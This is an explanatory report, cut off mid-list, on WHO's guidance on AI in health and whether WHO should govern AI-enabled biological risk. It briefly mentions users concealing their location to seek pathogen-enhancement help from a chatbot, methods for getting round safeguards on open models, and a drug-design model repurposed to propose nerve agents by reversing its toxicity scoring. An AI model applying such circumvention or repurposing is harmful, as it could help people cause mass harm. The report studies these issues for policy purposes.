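# WHO's work on AI in health and whether it should lead to a role in AI-enabled biological risk

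## WHO's powers, AI in health care and AI-enabled biological risk

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health, advises the health ministries of its 194 member states and coordinates the international response when a disease spreads across borders. Since 2021 it has also published ethics advice on AI for health, a term that covers AI in medical care, public health, health administration, medical research and drug development. In September, WHO (2026) released the most recent piece, *Artificial Intelligence-related health research*, on the ethics review of health studies that involve AI.

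AI has also become a concern for WHO's work on outbreaks. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, warns that AI is likely to make it easier for malicious people to do harm with biology. More than forty biologists, AI researchers and public health specialists signed it. AI-enabled biological risk usually means the risk that AI makes it easier to cause an outbreak or other biological harm, deliberately or by accident. In February 2026 a group of organisations and academics raised the issue with WHO's members in an open letter, IT for Change's *Biosecurity Issues in the PABS Negotiations* (2026). They wrote that AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms with made-to-order DNA) were outpacing existing safeguards, and that governments negotiating part of a WHO pandemic treaty were paying too little attention to this.

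WHO advises on AI in medicine and is also responsible for dealing with outbreaks, which AI may make easier to cause. Whether its work on medical AI is a reason to give it duties over AI-enabled biological risk or to keep it out depends a good deal on what it can require others to do.

### Who decides at WHO

The World Health Assembly is WHO's highest governing body, according to WHO's *Governance* page. Every member state has a seat, and it meets each May. An Executive Board carries out the Assembly's decisions. According to the Australian Department of Health's *World Health Organization frequently asked questions* (2025), 34 states sit on the Board at a time, for three years each. WHO specifies that their representatives speak for their governments, not for themselves. The permanent staff, or Secretariat, number about 8,000 and work in Geneva, in six regional offices and in individual countries.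 The Assembly appoints their head, the Director-General, on the Board's nomination.

Much of the WHO staff's work begins with a request from governments. *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*, a WHO daily bulletin from the May 2026 Assembly, gives examples. Governments passed a resolution on teleradiology, in which scans are sent to a specialist elsewhere to read. The resolution noted the growing use of AI in radiology and asked WHO to write guidance. Another resolution, on precision medicine, would cost the Secretariat an estimated $2.98 million to carry out. A role in AI-enabled biological risk would probably start the same way, with enough governments willing to ask for it and someone willing to fund it.

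WHO's membership is less clear than it used to be. *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO* (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026) reported in January that the United States had completed its exit while owing more than $130 million. WHO does not accept that the exit is legally binding, because the United States has not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) adds that the May Assembly moved to suspend American voting rights by 2027 and left Argentina's status unresolved. Several of the leading AI developers are American companies, so the dispute affects any plan that needs the US government's help.

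### Guidance, regulations and treaties

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) empowers WHO to "propose conventions, agreements and regulations, and make recommendations". These instruments differ greatly.

States have no legal duty to follow WHO guidance, and all of WHO's published advice on AI for health is of this kind. Guidance can still matter a lot where a country has no rules of its own. WHO wrote its 2024 guidance on laboratory biosecurity with countries that lack regulations on the subject in mind. Biosecurity means measures that prevent the theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological material or knowledge. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *WHO updates guidelines to safeguard labs*, the document already lists AI among the new technologies whose risks laboratories should reduce.

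Regulations that the Assembly adopts bind every WHO member that does not object in time. The relevant ones here are the International Health Regulations (IHR), under which states report and respond to health events that may cross borders. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page, the IHR bind 196 countries, two more than WHO has members. The latest amendments, in force since September 2025, apply to 182 of them. The IHR require each country to maintain the capacity to detect outbreaks and to notify WHO of serious ones, but they do not give WHO a way to punish a country that does not report one.

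A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and it can take years to negotiate and bring into force. Before 2025 WHO's members had adopted two binding global agreements, the IHR and a convention on tobacco control, according to WHO's *Pandemic prevention, preparedness and response agreement* (2025). The third is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments began negotiating in 2021 and the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. States cannot sign it until they agree an annex on how countries will share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and the benefits that come from them. In July 2026 WHO (2026) reported that negotiators needed more time. Once the annex is settled, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. WHO stresses that even then the agreement will give it no authority to impose lockdowns or vaccine mandates. After five years of work the treaty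 does not yet bind any state, while AI models change within months.

### Two problems that share a name

People who speak of "AI risks in health" may mean either of two quite different things.

In the first, a medical tool fails the patient it was meant to help. Suppose a hospital uses a large multimodal model (LMM), WHO's 2024 term for a general-purpose AI model that accepts and produces several kinds of data, such as text and images. The model leaves an allergy out of its summary of a patient's record, and a busy doctor trusts the summary. Everyone involved was trying to help the patient. eNCA's *WHO weighs up AI risks and benefits for healthcare* reported that WHO warned about the pitfalls of rushing to adopt such models when it issued guidance on them in January 2024.

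In the second, someone causes biological harm using AI. The person may be malicious, or may be a well-meaning scientist, because much of the worry concerns dual-use research, which is done for good ends but has results that could also be used to cause harm. WHO Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* allows for both deliberate misuse and unintended harm.

| | A medical tool fails a patient | AI helps someone cause biological harm |
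|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | Developers, hospitals or clinicians, by mistake | A malicious user, or a researcher whose work goes wrong |
| Who is hurt | The patient, or a group the tool serves badly | Anyone the outbreak reaches, in any country |
| What reveals the danger | Trials, patients' outcomes, error reports | Company records, tests before release, suspicious DNA orders; failing those, the outbreak |
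| Who can prevent it | Developers, medical regulators, hospitals, clinicians | AI developers, DNA suppliers, laboratories, research funders, governments |

In health care, a more accurate AI model is usually safer. But someone planning a biological attack also wants an accurate model, so an improvement that makes care safer can increase the risk of misuse. A regulator who checks only whether a model works would approve one that a biosecurity specialist would examine more closely.

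The evidence for the two kinds of risk differs just as much. Doctors learn that a drug or device is bad by counting what happens to patients, and the May 2026 Assembly committed governments to include patients' reports in the monitoring of medicines. The same method would suit medical AI. Deliberate biological attacks are too rare for this, and the early signs lie with private firms. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, in which users hid which country they were in while asking its model, Claude, for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. No hospital or health ministry could have seen those requests. Analysts at Harvard's Belfer Center point out that public health systems often spot a threat only after it has begun to spread.

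On its *AIxBio* page, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security names two harms that governments should deal with first: AI that makes it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and AI that makes it much easier to create new ones. It includes epidemics among animals and plants as well as people in these harms. WHO's job is human health, so other agencies would be responsible first for an attack on cattle or wheat.

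Two specialists in vaccine manufacturing and health security describe four checkpoints for prevention in *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article that the vaccine alliance Gavi republished in August 2026. Developers can build limits into a model, companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer, and laboratories and funders can review a risky experiment before it starts. The last checkpoint is surveillance for unusual outbreaks. WHO knows surveillance best and has some standing with laboratories, but it has little to do with limits on models or checks on DNA orders.

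### General-purpose models and biological design tools

AI-enabled biological risk has two technical sources: general-purpose models and biological design tools. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, learn mainly from text and will answer questions on almost anything. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological components. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, chatbots can gather and explain scientific information and help plan experiments, while biological design tools can generate new sequences.

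NTI's signatories warn that help with knowledge and troubleshooting could let more people attempt something they could not manage before, while better design could let a skilled group produce something worse than nature does. Agreement is growing on the first danger. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, concluded in April that improving AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

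The ceiling is harder to judge. Gavi's article reports that researchers used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the designs worked when the team built them. One of the models, Evo 2, performed poorly on proteins from human viruses. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Turning a designed sequence into a threat would also take several laboratory steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that the danger depends on the user's skill, intent and access to laboratories as well as on the software.

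The two sources are starting to merge. Biological design tools are hard to use because they require knowledge of both biology and computing, but an AI agent (a general-purpose model that can plan and run other software by itself) may take over part of that work. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, argues that the combination may have abilities that testing either part alone would miss. The Forum is an industry body whose members build the general-purpose models, so it has an interest in how governments assign blame. Still, it concedes that no single organisation can manage these risks, and it does not exempt its own members.

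The two problems in the table also overlap here. A model that designs proteins for a new medicine is a biological design tool, and because drug development counts as AI for health, it belongs to a field WHO already advises on.

### Five roles WHO might take

"A role for WHO" can mean anything from publishing information to carrying out compulsory inspections. The possible roles fall into five types, listed here in rough order of how much each would require of governments and companies.

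1. Advising. WHO writes guidance and leaves states to use it. It does this already for dual-use research, with a global framework on the responsible use of the life sciences. WHO's *Q&A on governing dual-use research* (2026) shows laboratory heads how to apply the framework to their own work, and an InterAcademy Partnership notice, *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research*, announces a training course to go with it. A WHO advisory group on the responsible use of the life sciences supplies outside expertise.

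2. Setting standards. A standard is precise enough for someone to check whether a product or an organisation meets it. Hospitals around the world record diagnoses with the codes in WHO's International Classification of Diseases. The equivalent for biological risk might be one shared definition of the DNA orders that a supplier must examine before filling them.

3. Collecting and sharing reports of events. Under the IHR a government that finds a dangerous outbreak has to notify WHO whatever the source, natural or not. WHO then checks the report and warns other countries. A version for AI would pass on attempts at misuse, such as the five that Anthropic disclosed, before anyone fell ill. At present no company owes WHO such a report.

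4. Testing AI systems. Here the aim is to measure uplift: how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools. Companies run such tests themselves. In 2025 several of them released models with stronger safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). WHO could run tests of its own or review the companies' results.

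5. Inspecting or enforcing. An inspector goes in and looks; an enforcer can impose a penalty. WHO's joint external evaluations come part of the way. In September 2024 one such mission spent five days assessing how well South Africa could detect and respond to outbreaks. But these visits measure readiness and do not hunt for wrongdoing, and Zambia's own public health institute convened the one held there in 2023. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, has no inspection body at all. To make WHO an inspector of AI companies, governments would have to set up for AI the kind of standing inspectorate that the convention lacks for the weapons themselves.

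## WHO's guidance on AI for health, 2021 to 2026

WHO's guidance on AI for health is mostly for people who want to use AI in patient care. Since 2021 WHO has issued ethical principles, notes for regulators, long guidance on large multi-modal models, a paper on drug development, and reports on research and policy-making. The two papers from 2024 are the most detailed. Together they contain one paragraph on biological misuse, in which WHO confuses chemical weapons with biological ones.

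### Six principles (2021)

In June 2021 WHO published its first global report on AI and health. It had consulted 20 experts, who set out the likely benefits and risks, including bias, threats to patient safety and loss of privacy, and reached consensus on six principles. WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* describes the report as the product of eighteen months of deliberation. WHO restated the principles in its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models (LMMs), *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, which has the same main title as the 2021 report. In practice, the principles mean the following.

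- Protect autonomy: people, not software, stay in charge of medical decisions. Patients understand what part AI plays in their care, and valid consent protects their data.
- Promote well-being, safety and the public interest: designers meet the regulators' requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy for a well-defined use, and someone keeps checking quality afterwards. Nobody uses AI where another method would avoid a harm.
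- Ensure transparency, "explainability" and intelligibility: developers publish enough about a tool, before anyone deploys it, for the public to debate it. They explain it in terms that each audience can follow.
- Foster responsibility and accountability: trained people use the tool under suitable conditions, with humans supervising at set points. Anyone harmed by a decision based on AI can question it and seek redress.
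- Ensure inclusiveness and equity: tools serve people of every age, sex, income and ethnicity, in poor countries as well as rich ones, and someone monitors whether any group fares worse.
- Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable: a tool fits the long-term needs of health systems, workplaces and the environment.

These statements are so general that agreement on them among twenty experts settles little, but the experts also gave firmer advice. They wanted regulators to demand evidence from randomised trials, because a good score on old data in a laboratory is a poor guide to how a tool will perform in a clinic. They wanted companies and government agencies to assess a tool's effects on ethics, human rights and safety, and an independent party to audit the assessment before and after the tool came into use. They also suggested that developers of high-risk AI might need a licence. ITU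 (2022) later issued the guidance in its own series as an informative publication, a type that contains no mandatory provisions.

At the launch, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned that AI "can also be misused and cause harm", according to UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021). The principles deal mostly with unintended harm. "Human safety" could cover weapons, but the practical steps under it concern accuracy and quality control.

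In 2023 WHO published *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*, written in consultation with regulators around the world. It offers principles that governments can use to draft or adapt their own guidance on AI.

### The 2024 guidance on large multimodal models

The 2021 experts had seen no sign that generative AI would reach clinics so soon. ChatGPT then gained an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, and WHO asked its expert group to apply the six principles to LMMs. The group first mapped the models' potential benefits and risks for users. It then considered health systems and societies, and searched the literature for uses and criticisms. WHO published the resulting guidance, which covers five uses, in January 2024.

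In diagnosis and clinical care, an LMM can scan a patient's whole record much faster than a doctor and may suggest a rare condition the doctor had not considered. Several American health systems were already testing a model that drafted replies to patients' messages, although the drafts needed heavy editing. WHO cited one study in which independent evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to doctors' for nearly 80% of 195 questions from an online forum. In another study it cited, models summarising a simple set of facts made something up between 3% and 27% of the time.

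Those figures describe the models of 2023, and newer ones are far more capable. WHO's concern about automation bias, when a clinician overlooks an error they should have spotted, is probably still more relevant than the figures, because a busy doctor has less reason to check a model that is nearly always right.

Patients can also use LMMs directly to understand a condition, get reminders and advice, or find a clinical trial. They are less likely than a doctor to notice a wrong answer, and what they type may not stay private. WHO cited the case of a man in Belgium with anxiety who died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversation with a chatbot. It also said it is unclear whether many of these products count as medical tools, which regulators examine closely, or "wellness" apps, which they mostly do not.

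The clerical use may be the most welcome. Paperwork takes between a quarter and a half of a doctor's time, according to a study WHO cited, and one physician reported that software built on an LMM had freed up as much as two hours a day. However, a slight change in the wording of a request can produce a completely different health record. WHO still thought that checking a draft would be less work than writing it.

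In teaching, an LMM can simulate a patient with a rare disease or explain a diagnosis step by step to a nursing student. If the explanation is wrong, the student learns the mistake.

The fifth use is scientific research and drug development, where LMMs can summarise papers, analyse data and help design new compounds. WHO's concerns were invented references, a bias towards research from rich countries, and the fact that an AI model cannot take responsibility for a paper. It left the risks of AI in drug development to a separate publication, which came out two months later and mentions weapons.

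Beyond the five uses, WHO worried about who controls the technology. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A health system that depends on one company's model will struggle if the company drops it or updates it only for rich countries, especially if staff have lost the skills the model replaced.

### A hospital chatbot from developer to patient

WHO organised its advice around what it calls the AI value chain. A developer trains a general model, a provider adapts the model into a product, and a deployer, such as a hospital or a health ministry, puts the product to use. One company can do all three. The guidance contains 41 recommendations: 20 on development, nine on provision, ten on deployment, and one each on liability and international governance.

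Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions after surgery, built on a general model trained by a large technology company. WHO asks that company to assess privacy risks before it processes people's data, to be open about what the training data contain, and to pay a living wage to the workers who filter out violent material. Doctors and patients should have a say in the design from early on. The company should also look for failures before release. It can run a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that the model has failed and works backwards to the cause, or use red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

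These duties fall on the developer because nobody who later deploys or uses the model can carry them out. The hospital did not choose the training data and cannot change them. For the same reason, WHO wants governments to audit models early in development and set requirements for their predictability and safety. A developer that does not want its model used in medicine can refuse to license it for that purpose, block medical questions, or add a clear warning to the answers.

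A software firm, the provider, now adapts the model by training it further on the hospital's discharge leaflets and connecting it to the appointment system. This probably turns the chatbot into a medical device. WHO quoted a British regulator who thought a general-purpose model was unlikely to qualify as a device if its developer made no medical claims for it, but a model adapted for medical purposes was likely to. The firm, the developer or both would then have to prove that the product performs as advertised. A government agency should assess and approve it, and the more the firm has changed the original model, the more evidence it should have to provide. If the chatbot supports clinical decisions, nobody should test it on patients before approval except in an authorised trial, although a government can set up a supervised "sandbox" for testing. WHO doubted that chatbots at the time could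 meet European or American device standards.

The hospital, as deployer, should not offer the chatbot on a ward for the very old if it knows that the training data came mainly from younger adults. It should also put warnings where patients will see them, train its staff, offer the chatbot in the languages its patients speak, and withdraw it if it is doing harm. When a chatbot is used on a large scale, independent auditors should publish how it performs for different groups, such as older or disabled patients.

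Suppose the chatbot tells a patient to keep taking a blood thinner that she should have stopped, and she bleeds badly. The hospital blames the software firm, which blames the developer's training data. WHO's only recommendation on liability is that she should be able to claim compensation however hard it is to divide the blame. It discussed three ways of doing this. A European Union proposal of the time would have let a court presume causation, unless the company proved otherwise, once she showed that the company had broken a relevant duty and that the AI had probably played a part. Strict liability would hold the companies responsible for any error, but would discourage some useful products. A no-fault fund would pay her without deciding who was to blame, as some countries already do for injuries from vaccines. The first two would help her only if she found out that an AI model was involved.

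WHO was much less specific about international governance. It described other people's proposals without choosing among them: a publicly funded research agency modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory; a single secure facility for the riskiest AI, with a ban on building it anywhere else; and a treaty regime like those for nuclear arms. It recommended that governments support developing international rules collectively, and that rich countries and large technology companies not write those rules alone. It wanted closer cooperation within the United Nations but asked for no new power for itself. Only one of the 41 recommendations gives WHO anything to do. Under it, governments and "international agencies such as WHO" should publish target product profiles, which describe what a medical LMM should be like.

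### Where the 2024 guidance stops

WHO limited the guidance to general models that people use, or may use, in health care, but noted that most of it could apply to any general model. This limit excludes fewer models than it seems to, because people ask every popular chatbot medical questions. The guidance's subject matter restricts its scope far more than this limit does.

WHO listed at least eight risks for developers to address: bias; privacy; the treatment of data workers; carbon and water footprints; false information and hate speech; safety and cybersecurity; the loss of human authority over knowledge; and exclusive control of models. Biological misuse is not on the list, and the text gives little support for including it under "safety and cybersecurity". The passages on cybersecurity are about hackers who shut down hospital systems, tamper with training data or trick a model into deleting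 records, and "safety" mostly means the safety of patients. The guidance never mentions biological weapons, and the only weapons it names are nuclear, in the passage on treaties.

WHO's guidance did discuss a model relevant to biology, ESMFold, a protein language model from a large technology company. ESMFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, which makes it a biological design tool, and its developers used it to generate a database of more than 600 million structures. WHO was concerned that the company had disbanded the team and might stop paying to keep the database running. That is a reasonable concern for public health. A biosecurity specialist would also have asked what else such a model could help someone do, but WHO did not.

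WHO explicitly made no recommendation on whether governments should assess all foundation models, regardless of their use, or only the largest. Its experts were concerned that universal rules might suit the biggest companies and lock in their dominance. This gap matters more for biological misuse than for medicine. A medical regulator can wait to examine a model until someone adapts it for patients. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will not submit the model for approval as a medical device, so a government that looks only at medical products would never examine it.

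WHO's advice on open models has a similar gap. WHO saw advantages in these models because small firms and non-profits can build on them cheaply and outsiders can inspect them. It acknowledged that they are vulnerable to misuse, and cited researchers whose methods for getting round the safeguards on open systems also worked on closed ones. WHO still urged governments to encourage open models by requiring that any model built with public money be widely accessible. It added that open research in public facilities, including work on next-generation models, should take place in controlled settings with public oversight.

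For a clinic in a poor country this is mostly good advice, since the clinic can adapt an open model to a local language and keep it when a foreign company loses interest. But wide release removes a control on biological misuse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block certain requests, as WHO itself had suggested for medical questions, but it cannot do so once people have their own copies.

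The expert group's membership may explain part of this. The 21 experts named in the acknowledgements (WHO's annex mentions 20) came from bioethics centres, law faculties, universities, data institutes and digital-rights organisations, and none was listed with a biosecurity body. Affiliations don't show everything the members knew, and at least one, Partha Majumder, worked at an institute of biomedical genomics. The group's method probably mattered as much. It started from the uses of LMMs in health care and asked what could go wrong for the user, the patient and the health system, an approach that doesn't cover someone who sets out to cause an outbreak.

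The guidance's omission of biological misuse is weak evidence that WHO could not deal with the subject, since nobody had asked this group to. It is better evidence that WHO's process for medical AI does not identify biological misuse unprompted, because the guidance included drug development among its five uses and mentioned a protein model.

### What WHO wrote about weapons

WHO published its separate paper on drug development, *Benefits and risks of using artificial intelligence for pharmaceutical development and delivery*, in March 2024. It is a discussion paper by the same expert group, and most of it is about whether AI will produce medicines for neglected diseases or only for profitable ones. It also gives good examples of the benefits. Researchers trained a model on about 7,500 compounds, used it to screen 6,680 others, and found a candidate antibiotic against *Acinetobacter baumannii*,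 a bacterium that causes infections in hospitals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a company used AI to search the medical literature and in four days identified an existing drug, baricitinib, as a possible treatment. WHO later recommended it for severe cases.

The paragraph on weapons is in the section on safety. WHO wrote that in less than six hours an algorithm could be used to find 40,000 "toxic chemical compounds that could be used as biological weapons". WHO's source was a feature in the Financial Times.

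The figures match an experiment that *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* describes. At an arms control conference in 2021, a speaker explained how a team at his company, Urbina and colleagues, had used algorithms for predicting new medicines to look for nerve agents. Working from public data, the algorithms proposed thousands of structures resembling VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents known, as well as VX itself. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, explains that the model normally lowered a molecule's score if it was likely to be toxic, and that the team reversed this so that toxicity raised the score.

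Nerve agents are chemical weapons. They poison the people they reach, but they do not reproduce or spread from person to person as an infection does. They also come under a different treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an inspectorate. WHO's sentence contradicts itself because such toxic chemicals are not biological weapons, and it does not provide evidence about AI and outbreaks. It also goes a little beyond what the experiment found. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction. As the review argues, the worrying result was how easily a tool for designing medicines could be used to design toxic molecules instead, whether or not any particular molecule would have worked.

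CenterWatch repeated the mistake in *WHO Examines Risks, Rewards of Using AI in Clinical Trials*, a report for the clinical trials industry, writing that AI algorithms could be used to identify bioweapons within hours.

WHO's conclusions were sensible but thin. It accepted that people could do such research without AI, but argued that AI's speed, accuracy and spread made the concern greater. It pointed to its own 2022 framework on dual-use research and said that governments would have to introduce laws and regulations, but did not say what those laws should require, of whom, or at what point in a drug's development. The next steps at the end of the paper cover neglected populations, unmet medical needs and possible new ethics guidance on data and regulation, but not weapons.

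Elsewhere in the paper, WHO argued for more openness, presenting open data as one way to spread the benefits of AI and warning that exclusive control of algorithms would shut out academics, non-profits and poorer countries. It discussed privacy, consent and commercial rights as limits on sharing, but did not consider whether some biological data should stay restricted because of what a model could learn from them. Evo 2's developers made that kind of judgement when they chose which viruses to leave out of its training data.

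### Policy and research ethics in 2026

WHO's later work covers more areas of health care. Its *Artificial intelligence* page lists a July 2025 technical brief on AI in traditional medicine. The page dates the LMM guidance to March 2025, although WHO first published it in January 2024.

In 2026 WHO published a discussion paper on how AI could change the way governments make health policy. Digital Watch's *WHO outlines opportunities and risks of AI in health policy* reported that it covers how officials define health problems, design options and assess results. WHO's department for data, digital health and AI wrote it with the science department. According to Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI*, the paper makes humans responsible for framing the questions, judging the evidence and weighing the ethics. Tanja Kuchenmüller, a unit head in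 WHO's science department, said that AI "should strengthen human deliberation, not replace it". This extends the 2021 principle of autonomy from doctors to civil servants.

The September 2026 report on the ethics review of AI-related health research is more relevant to biological misuse, because ethics committees see studies before they begin and could serve as a checkpoint for dual-use work. But these committees usually focus on protecting study participants. A project to design a new protein on a computer may have no participants, so it might never reach a committee. If it did, the members would need to know which designs are dangerous, and expertise in consent and privacy would not be enough to judge that. Ethics review could help with AI-enabled biological risk only if research institutions had committees review a wider range of projects and broadened their members' expertise.

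### Reception and uptake

Some reactions to the LMM guidance concerned access to care. Gavi published comments from Philippe Gerwill, an adviser to the responsible-AI initiative AI 2030, who saw LMMs as a pivotal tool where doctors are scarce. Jeremy Farrar, WHO's chief scientist at the time, said the technology could improve health care only if developers, regulators and users fully accounted for the risks. The guidance is consistent with both views. WHO expected a shortage of 10 million health workers by 2030 and thought LMMs might help to fill the gap once they were shown to be safe and effective.

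A harder objection is that the countries with the most to gain from the technology are the least able to follow WHO's advice. WHO wants a government agency to assess and approve LMMs for medical use, yet it describes regulators in poorer countries as under-resourced and overwhelmed by the work of regulating medicines. Its partial answer is that the recommendation applies "as resources permit", and that a government without a regulator can refuse to buy a system unless the company discloses how it trained the model and accepts outside audits. That works for products a health ministry buys, but not for chatbots that patients download themselves.

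WHO wrote of one government's plan for companies to submit their models to public evaluation voluntarily that a voluntary approach would probably be neither sufficient nor sustainable. WHO's own guidance is also voluntary, since it depends on governments choosing to act on it.

There is little evidence that countries have adopted the six principles or the recommendations on LMMs. In a submission to a United Nations body on its AI work with countries, WHO described training health workers and analysts in ten African countries, including Rwanda, Burkina Faso and Senegal, to use a data platform that shows where health services are falling short within a country. The training is practical help, and WHO plans to add AI to the platform, but neither is evidence that any of the ten countries has adopted the guidance.

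Similar wording in a national law would not show that the guidance influenced it either. WHO's experts drew on existing and proposed laws, including the European Union's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI, in framing their recommendations, so WHO may have followed the governments. Better evidence would be a regulator that cites the guidance in its rules, or a ministry that writes it into a contract.

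## The joint AI-for-health programme with ITU and WIPO

In its guidance, WHO asks governments to check that medical AI works before patients depend on it, which is hard without an agreed method. Since 2018 WHO has been trying to develop one with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications and their technical standards. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, copyright and similar rights, joined them in 2023. WHO's possible roles in AI-enabled biological risk include setting standards and testing AI systems, and this programme is the closest it has come to doing either with AI.

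### The focus group, 2018 to 2023

ITU set up the Focus Group on AI for Health in July 2018 and ran it with WHO until September 2023. The group aimed to create a standard framework for evaluating AI that helps with diagnosis, triage or treatment, according to its final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*. Anyone could join free of charge. ITU counted 103 people at the first meeting, at WHO in Geneva, and 18 more meetings followed. The chair, Thomas Wiegand, came from Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute. Fraunhofer HHI (2021) reported 127 participants at a meeting that September.

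Seven working groups dealt with matters that arise for any medical AI tool, such as ethics, regulation, data and clinical evaluation. Twenty-four topic groups each applied the working groups' advice to a particular medical problem, such as predicting falls among the elderly or detecting falsified medicines. A WHO official, Andreas Reis, chaired the working group on ethics. Officials from German, Chinese and Indian regulators also took part, and the European Medicines Agency sent an observer.

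The group's main idea was a common benchmark for each task. A developer who tests a tool alone can choose the patients and the measure of success, which can make the results impossible to compare with a rival's. With a benchmark, experts make those choices in advance. They define the task, collect cases, label each one with the correct answer, and score every tool on the same cases in the same way. The cases have to be new to the tool, since a model may do well on examples it saw in training. Members of the focus group also wrote free software, the Open Code Initiative, to help collect and label data, run the evaluation and prepare the results for regulators.

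The cases also have to come from the kinds of patients the tool is meant for. The topic group on maternal and child health built a model that predicts newborn deaths from five facts, including birth weight and the mother's age. More than 90% of the deaths occurred among the 5% of babies the model rated at highest risk. But the group warned that models trained in large cities do much worse in rural areas. In its data on 500,000 pregnancies in eight countries, models trained on data from several countries did better than models trained on data from one. A national regulator would struggle to assemble such data alone, which is a good reason to do this work through the UN.

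The focus group finished 36 documents and passed them to the ITU committee that can turn them into technical standards. ITU found that only 15 of the 24 topic groups got far enough to prepare a document, and it listed the groups on falsified medicines and diabetes as "archived". It described the work as "far from complete" and said that the focus group had not addressed large language models, because they became popular just as it was closing. Four months later WHO published its 41 recommendations on large multimodal models, so its most detailed advice covered a type of AI that its benchmarking programme had not yet considered.

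### Malaria: from microscope to benchmark

The topic group on malaria, led by Rose Nakasi of Makerere University in Uganda, began with the problem that many of the countries with the most malaria have too few skilled microscopists. The standard way to diagnose malaria is to look for parasites in a blood sample under a microscope.

Nakasi's team designed a 3D-printed adapter that attaches a smartphone to an ordinary microscope. The phone photographs the sample and a computer vision model checks the image for parasites. Nakasi presented the results at the programme's Singapore meeting in March 2025, and ITU (2025) reports an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen infected sample higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

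That is an excellent score, but it comes from the developers. The group's aims still included a standard benchmark, run on a platform such as Codabench, where different teams submit their models to the same test. So nearly seven years after the focus group began, the malaria group had a promising tool but not the common benchmark that the focus group had set out to create. Until there is one, a health ministry choosing between two malaria tools has no neutral comparison.

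Even a good benchmark would leave some questions open. Another topic group, on diagnosis at the point of care, reported that its AI found 96–100% of cases in field studies of cervical cancer screening in Kenya and Tanzania. The group still had trouble moving its models from one clinic to another, and said that patients needed a way to get treatment after diagnosis.

### From focus group to Global Initiative

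By 2023 the focus group was ending while interest in AI was growing, and the group's members wanted something permanent. WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* gives this as the reason for the new programme (GI-AI4H), which the agencies launched in July 2023. An earlier ITU agenda had referred to an initiative of ITU and WHO alone. WIPO's involvement added questions beyond benchmarking, such as who owns a model trained on patients' data and how a hospital in a poor country can get a licence to use it.

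Each agency has kept to its own field. ITU publishes technical specifications, WHO writes ethical and regulatory guidance, and WIPO produces guidelines, licensing toolkits and training on intellectual property. According to ITU, a steering committee of nine, with three members from each agency, takes the final decisions and should meet at least twice a year. WHO therefore cannot redirect the programme by itself. Staff from all three agencies form the secretariat.

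The focus group set out to evaluate medical AI, and the initiative also helps countries adopt it, with 12 to 18 countries as the first target. This makes sense for a health agency whose members are short of doctors, but it gives the programme a stake in the technology's success, which an independent tester would not have.

### Riyadh, Singapore and Hangzhou

Nearly 400 people from 42 countries took part in the first meeting, in Riyadh from 30 October to 2 November 2023, 42% of them online. ITU's *Preliminary Report of the 1st Workshop and Meeting* records that participants revived 15 topic groups under interim chairs and gave every group until 10 January 2024 to submit a work plan. On 6 December the officials managing the transition put all of this on hold because the three agencies had not yet completed a memorandum of understanding.

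Participants had expected to meet again in Singapore in March 2024, but the steering committee did not meet until September that year, according to ITU's *Global Initiative on AI for Health Meeting* (2025), and the Singapore meeting took place a year late, in March 2025. Two of the agencies had worked together for five years by then, and all three agreed on what they wanted. A joint programme on biological misuse would probably take longer to set up, since its members would also have to agree on who could see dangerous information.

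The Singapore meeting was smaller, with 40 people in the room and 111 online. Four working groups set out their plans.

- The data group promoted Croissant, a standard way to describe a dataset so that a computer can tell whether a number is a date, a diagnosis or a dose. The data would stay on their owners' servers. The group also began planning a protocol for exchanging data and models, with digital signatures and a record of where the data came from.
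- The regulation group promised a draft "template law" on AI in health by June 2025, drawing on more than 60 jurisdictions. It also discussed a treaty under which countries would recognise one another's approvals of medical AI, and treated it as a distant ambition.
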